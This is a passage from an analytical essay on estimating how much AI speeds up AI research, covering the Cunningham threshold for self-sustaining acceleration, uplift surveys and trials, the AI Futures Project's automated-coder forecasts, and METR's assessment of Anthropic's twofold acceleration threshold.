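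The last term, c, measures how much a model's capability, as scored by the ECI, rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at 6.5 from how models' ECI scores rise with training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute, and either one adds about 4.5 points. An ECI score is abstract, but Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that converts the score into an expected result on that test.

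The middle term, u, is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one ECI point. It is the term that depends on uplift. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

Suppose algorithms become 10% more efficient. If the return to research is 1, research effort must also rise by 10% to keep progress at the same rate, because the next improvements are harder to find. The better algorithms add about 0.6 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 9%, AI raises effort by only about 5.5%, so progress slows unless the company also hires people or buys chips. At 15% per point, AI supplies almost all of the extra effort needed.

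The inputs are roughly consistent with observed progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it should add about 7 ECI points a year. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add another 9 or 10. The total of 16 to 18 is a little above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the top score has gained since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

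### From reported uplift to an ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on u. They get their estimate of 9% by spreading the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey over 16 ECI points. The table repeats the calculation for the 1.4x and 2x gains in value from METR's survey of technical workers. The last column also applies the Cobb–Douglas formula with a labor share of one third, because the surveys asked about people's productivity, not total research effort.

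| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Rise per point if labor were all of research | Rise per point if labor's share is one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 9% | 2.9% |
| 2x | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.4x | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 15% |

The correction for labor's share is large. With a labor share of one third, the labor multiplier would have to rise by about 59% per ECI point to meet the condition. The correction may be too large, though, because it assumes that better AI contributes only labor. If better algorithms also let experiments run with less compute, research effort rises by more than the last column shows.

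Two of the assumptions behind the 9% don't matter much. The fourfold figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point span ends at a different model, Opus 4.8. If the right span were 20 points, the result would be 7%. Starting from the 0.84 multiplier in METR's 2025 trial, instead of from no uplift, would raise the 9% to about 10%.

A bigger problem is that 9% is an average over more than a year. Suppose uplift rose from 1x to 2x over the first 12 points and from 2x to 4x over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold if labor is the only input to research. Anthropic's surveys fit this pattern, with medians of 2x for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, but they aren't comparable enough to establish it. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising and don't rule out a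 self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The ECI is also too imprecise to measure u one model at a time. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate their threshold with Opus 4.8, which scores one point more than Opus 4.7. But the 90% interval around OpenAI's o3 model, for example, is about three points wide, so a one-point difference between two models may be noise. Averaging over 16 points is much more reliable.

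A general score may also not reflect the abilities that matter most for research. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general scores with their scores in the two fields. The advantage in software engineering has been consistent across most generations, so it probably doesn't distort the change in general score from one Claude model to a much later one. It would matter more if a modeler applied the result to another company's models, which might gain the same number of points mostly in mathematics.

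### How firm the threshold is

The 15% threshold is uncertain because the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% implied by the fourfold uplift. But tenfold progress doesn't fit well with the rest of the calibration, because with c at 6.5, algorithms alone would add 15 ECI points a year, more than the whole observed trend of 14.

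Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If this raises the growth of total research inputs from threefold to fourfold a year, while algorithms still improve threefold a year, the threshold rises to about 19%.

The value of 6.5 for c depends on algorithms and training compute being interchangeable. Some research suggests that recent algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, better algorithms may add less capability when a company stops increasing its training compute, which is the situation the condition describes. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version in which capability eventually stops rising until the company gets more compute, no matter how good the algorithms are. But researchers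 who knew they couldn't get more compute might look for a different kind of improvement.

AI can still affect the pace of research if it misses the threshold. The condition holds staff and chips fixed, but AI companies are adding both quickly. In the example of a 10% improvement in algorithms, even a contribution of 2 or 3% from AI lets companies keep up the pace with less hiring and fewer new chips. Companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more compute, which is a separate feedback loop.

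In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is most useful for seeing which numbers matter. Its conclusion that progress is currently below the threshold is fairly safe if uplift is 2x or less and has risen steadily, but not if the fourfold figure is right and most of the gain is recent.

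### Other ways to estimate the missing term

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate u, which doesn't require an uplift study. It assumes that a laboratory can get more AI labor by using a better model or by running more copies of the same one. Older estimates imply that a one-point increase in ECI adds about as much AI labor as running 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers gives u.

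This makes the threshold look high. If one point is worth 30% more copies, a company would need to spend over half its research budget on running AI workers to reach 15% per point. If it spent 10%, u would be between 1.5% and 3%, similar to the last column of the table for uplifts of 2x and 4x. No company has published its share. The 15–30% range also comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and older models, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

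*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses METR's time horizon, rather than uplift studies or the ECI, to estimate the share of research tasks that AI can do. It assumes that research tasks vary in length like the 96 tasks in METR's data. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes on new tasks fast enough and also becomes cheaper to run fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though the paper avoids presenting this figure as a probability. The model leaves out experiment compute, and adding a compute bottleneck would probably lower the figure.

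The assumption about task lengths seems doubtful. At the paper's central values, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, about 72% of that work is automated in six months. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. Being able to do a task isn't the same as leading it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that METR's tasks are a poor stand-in for research.

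Existing uplift figures compare working with AI to working without it, while u concerns the gain from a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues call these figures a direct but loose measure of u, and would prefer a randomized trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. Such a trial could give every engineer the same agent software and randomly vary the model. Nobody would have to give up AI, which should reduce the selection problem that damaged METR's second trial. The trial at the Indian IT services firm comes close, since it varies which Claude models people can use, but it measures performance on programming tests, not research.

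A trial like this would work best if it compared models several ECI points apart. If uplift doubles over 16 points, engineers with a model five points better should get about 1.24 times as much done, and if it quadruples, about 1.54 times. At 15% per point, they would get more than 2 times as much done even if labor were the only input to research, and about 10 times as much if labor's share is one third. A moderately large trial could distinguish between these possibilities, but it would still measure a gain in labor, and converting that into research effort would require an estimate of how much compute limits researchers.

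## How forecasters and AI companies have used the evidence

Forecasters use uplift mainly to estimate when AI will automate coding, while Anthropic uses it to judge whether AI has sped up its research enough to cross a warning threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has come to rely more on uplift, though measurements of it are still poor.

### From AI 2027 to the December 2025 model

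AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional AI company whose agents speed up its research. In early 2026, the agents make the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them, and by March 2027, when AI has automated coding, four times as fast.

These multipliers apply to progress, after allowing for limited compute and other bottlenecks, so the labor multipliers would have to be much larger. Under the Cobb–Douglas form with a labor share of one third, a 1.5x speedup requires about 3.4 times as much labor, and a 4x speedup requires 64 times as much. METR had not yet published its first trial, so the group had to rely largely on judgment.

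In its December 2025 model, the group assumed smaller speedups before full automation. The model's median coding uplift for the start of 2026 was 1.6x, meaning that AI helped as much as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. The group used METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an "automated coder" would have to be. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, if it had to give up one or the other. *Q1 2026 timelines update* moved group member Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

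METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized this reliance on the time horizon. One of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model determines whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggested that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow this range considerably. A member of the AI Futures Project doubted this because so little evidence existed about current uplift or its trend.

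### Doubling the gain until AI can replace the engineers

By August, uplift had become the group's favorite method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave it more weight than time horizons or AI companies' revenue. In the simplest version, they subtract 1 from the uplift to get the gain, then assume that the gain doubles at a fixed rate until AI can replace the engineers. The time this takes is:

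$$T = d \,\log_2 \frac{U^{*}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is 2x today, that an automated coder will exist when uplift reaches 20x, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's 2x is a reasonable guess based on several figures that aren't directly comparable. He treats the 1.04x from METR's repeat trial as roughly a lower bound. The highest figure is the 4x average from Anthropic's staff survey. He also uses a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI multiplies AI research labor by 1.7. None of these figures measures how much faster engineers at an AI company write software with AI.

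The group's full model can also start from today's uplift and its growth rate. It then infers how capable an automated coder must be, and allows for AI speeding up its own development on the way there. The authors combined the results of all three methods with their own judgment to get these forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
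|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, time horizons and revenue gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favored values that fit their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

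### The starting point matters less than the doubling time

The table applies the formula from August 2026 and keeps the 20x threshold. The 3.5-month doubling time is the group's estimate from Anthropic's surveys. The 7-month doubling time comes from METR's survey of technical workers, whose median estimate of their uplift in value rose from 1.3x to 2x in a year.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
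|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | March 2029 | April 2030 | October 2031 |
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 1.7x | January 2028 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

Halving the starting gain (the speedup minus 1) delays the automated coder by only one doubling time. With a 5-month doubling time, the automated coder takes 21 months from a start of 2x, 33 months from 1.2x, and 44 months from 1.04x. Replacing Kokotajlo's guess of 2x with 1.04x, the lowest estimate from METR's repeat trial, therefore delays the forecast by about two years. The formula can't use the 0.84x from METR's first trial, because doubling a negative gain never produces the required gain of 19.

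The doubling time matters more because the whole wait is proportional to it, and it is also harder to measure. Respondents to METR's survey expected the uplift in the value of their work to rise only from 2x to 2.5x in the following year. That implies a doubling time of about 20 months, which would put the automated coder in late 2033 if uplift starts at 2x. Their answers cover many kinds of technical work, so they may be a poor guide to coding at an AI company. But they show how much the forecast depends on the doubling time a modeler picks.

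### Has the survey bias stayed constant?

Kokotajlo's doubling time relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys. The median answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 1.25x, and the geometric mean for Mythos Preview seven months later was 4x. The gain (the multiplier minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings, so it doubled roughly every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual capability trend, so the group instead used the later date at which the trend would have reached that level, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

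The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this wouldn't affect the trend much unless the bias had grown significantly. That is true if people always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. If they always triple it, the true gain rose from about 0.08 to 1, which is still 3.6 doublings. But other constant biases do change the trend. If people always report 1.2 times their true uplift, the true figures are 1.04x and 3.33x, so the gain doubled nearly six times and the surveys would understate how fast it is growing.

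A growing bias would have the opposite effect and make the forecast date later. Suppose the earlier 1.25x was accurate, but staff in the later survey reported three times the true gain, so the true uplift was 2x. The gain would then have doubled about every 6 months over the same trend-adjusted period, and the formula would give November 2028 instead of May. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is between 6 months and the group's 3.5 because he partly deferred to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

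One reason to expect the bias to grow is that people do more of a task as AI gets faster at it, so the time they feel they are saving increasingly exceeds the value they gain. In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and pull requests. Even if the engineer reported uplift on new tasks with perfect accuracy, they would overstate the gain in value by about 20% if AI doubled the speed of pull requests, and by about 60% if it made them five times as fast.

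The Sonnet 4.5 survey also selected people from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the Mythos Preview poll was much broader, so comparing them may understate the growth. With the two Opus surveys in between, four surveys of different people gave 1.25x, 2x, 2x and 4x. These figures are consistent with rapid growth but are poor evidence for any particular doubling time.

In a later poll, staff with Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As a rough check, true uplift on Kokotajlo's August curve would have been about 1.6x in April and 2.3x in October, which means staff would have exaggerated the gain about fivefold in April and eightfold in October. Either the bias grew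 or uplift grew faster than he assumed, and the poll can't show which. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them.

### What a 20-fold uplift would mean

The 20x threshold is also a judgment. The full model's median is 32x, but the group expects the real figure to be a little lower because the model doesn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32x in the simple formula adds only three or four months.

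A reader's comment on the August post questions whether any speedup of human programmers can show that a company could do without them. An AI that can do nothing alone could make programmers 20 times as productive and still produce nothing once they leave. In the formula L = mH + qN, a company would prefer AI alone to its engineers alone when qN, the labor AI does independently, exceeds H, the engineers' labor without AI. This happens at a total uplift of 2x if AI only adds independent labor, and at no level of uplift if it only assists people.

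The group's full model deals with this by assuming how quickly AI takes over coding tasks of different difficulty. This is sensible, but nearly all uplift studies measure people working with AI, so they provide little evidence for this assumption. Data on how much work agents complete without help would be more useful for setting the threshold.

### Anthropic's twofold test

In its system cards and risk reports, Anthropic considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of AI progress. It has mainly cited staff surveys and the growth of its models' scores on its own version of the ECI.

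Anthropic judged that the fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview meant less than a twofold effect on progress. This is plausible, because quadrupling labor raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6 if labor's share is one third. By the same calculation, the 12x from the October poll would raise research effort by a factor of 2.3, so whether Anthropic passes its own threshold now depends partly on how much to discount the surveys.

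METR objected to the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The objection is sound whether a company uses the answers to argue that AI has doubled the rate of progress or that it hasn't, since unreliable self-reports can't establish either.

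The ECI evidence suits the test better because it measures the models that the research produced. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimated speedup of at least 1.5x in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The first figure is a minimum, so it doesn't rule out 2x.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish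 1.97 from 2, so the public statement that the speedup was below 2 conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had.

METR also reviewed the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

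### An outside estimate of the acceleration

METR tried to measure the acceleration directly in a November 2026 assessment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR's includes unreleased models.

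METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and attributed roughly 80% of this acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Counting only that share of the extra growth gives an AI-driven speedup of about 1.7, or 1.4 to 2.4 across the interval. The data are consistent with Anthropic being on either side of the threshold, even if the 80% figure is exactly right.

METR gave several other reasons for caution, according to Infobae. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster. Anthropic's redactions also make it hard for outsiders to check how much of the change is attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.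 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised that the company would report on where it stands against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also derive a 1.7x AI-driven acceleration from METR's results. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They also estimated then that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and that uplift lagged the other measures. They now estimate that the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

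Every author forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, since a company would rather keep such an AI than all its human researchers. Extrapolating self-reported labor uplift gave a date of mid-2028, later than most of the group's other methods. Keeping only the runs of the full model that matched a 1.7x speedup in November gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May made the forecast slower.

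METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so the forecast no longer relied mainly on uplift studies. Using the overall rate of progress avoids converting individual productivity into research output. But selecting runs that match 1.7x treats a very uncertain estimate as exact. If the total acceleration is only 1.3x, at the low end of METR's range, the part due to AI is about 1.2x. The authors wrote the post quickly and warn that it may contain modeling errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

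A 1.7x acceleration of progress is also very different from a 1.7x labor multiplier, as Lifland and colleagues stress. If labor's share is one third and AI acts only as extra labor, raising research effort by a factor of 1.7 takes about five times the labor. It takes even more if growing training compute provides part of the normal pace of progress and hasn't accelerated. In the rough ECI calculation where algorithms add 7 points a year and compute adds 9 or 10, algorithms would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast, which takes almost 19 times the labor.

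Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x was for labor, so its match with the group's November figure doesn't show that the two agree. His estimate fits better with the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected for the year, because 1.7 times the labor gives about 1.2 times the research effort with a labor share of one third.

### How skeptics use the trials

Skeptics often respond to claims of large productivity gains by citing the slowdown measured in METR's 2025 trial. On LessWrong, after wunan posted about the twofold to threefold gains that Anthropic staff reported with Opus 4.5, a commenter rejected the figures because METR had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The objection is fair because the trial measured that error, but the trial doesn't show how large the error is for different people using newer tools.

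The trial is much weaker evidence against short timelines. Arguing against short timelines requires showing that AI will not greatly speed up AI research in the coming years, but the trial measured early-2025 tools on familiar open-source projects. Even assuming a present-day uplift of 1.04x delays Kokotajlo's simple forecast only to 2030. A skeptic would do better to question the 5-month doubling time, which no randomized trial supports.

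Advocates of high uplift can make a similar mistake. METR calculated from Anthropic's merged code that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every economic model it considered. This calculation assumes that each new line of code is as useful and concise as an old one. On GitHub, increases in code have led to much smaller increases in releases, which suggests that the assumption could be badly wrong.

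Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to produce an intelligence explosion. His evidence included the success rates of OpenAI's agents, which are relevant but don't measure how much the agents speed up research. thezvi also argues against judging the trend from public models, because the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once its unreleased models are included. Naam could still be right about the feedback, because even a large acceleration isn't necessarily self-sustaining.

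Critics of the AI 2027 timelines model have mostly objected to its assumption that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. This assumption could bring the forecast forward by many years, with little direct evidence to support it. The objection doesn't depend on any uplift study, and a trial showing high or low uplift today wouldn't answer it.

Switching to uplift reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The AI Futures Project treats exponential growth in the gain (uplift minus 1) as a reasonable default, and in its full model growth speeds up as AI approaches full automation of coding. Two surveys are too few to confirm either pattern. The rise from 1.3x to 2x in METR's survey fits both a gain that doubles every 7 months and a steady increase of 0.7 a year. Uplift would go from 2x to 20x in about two and a half years at the first rate and 26 years at the second.
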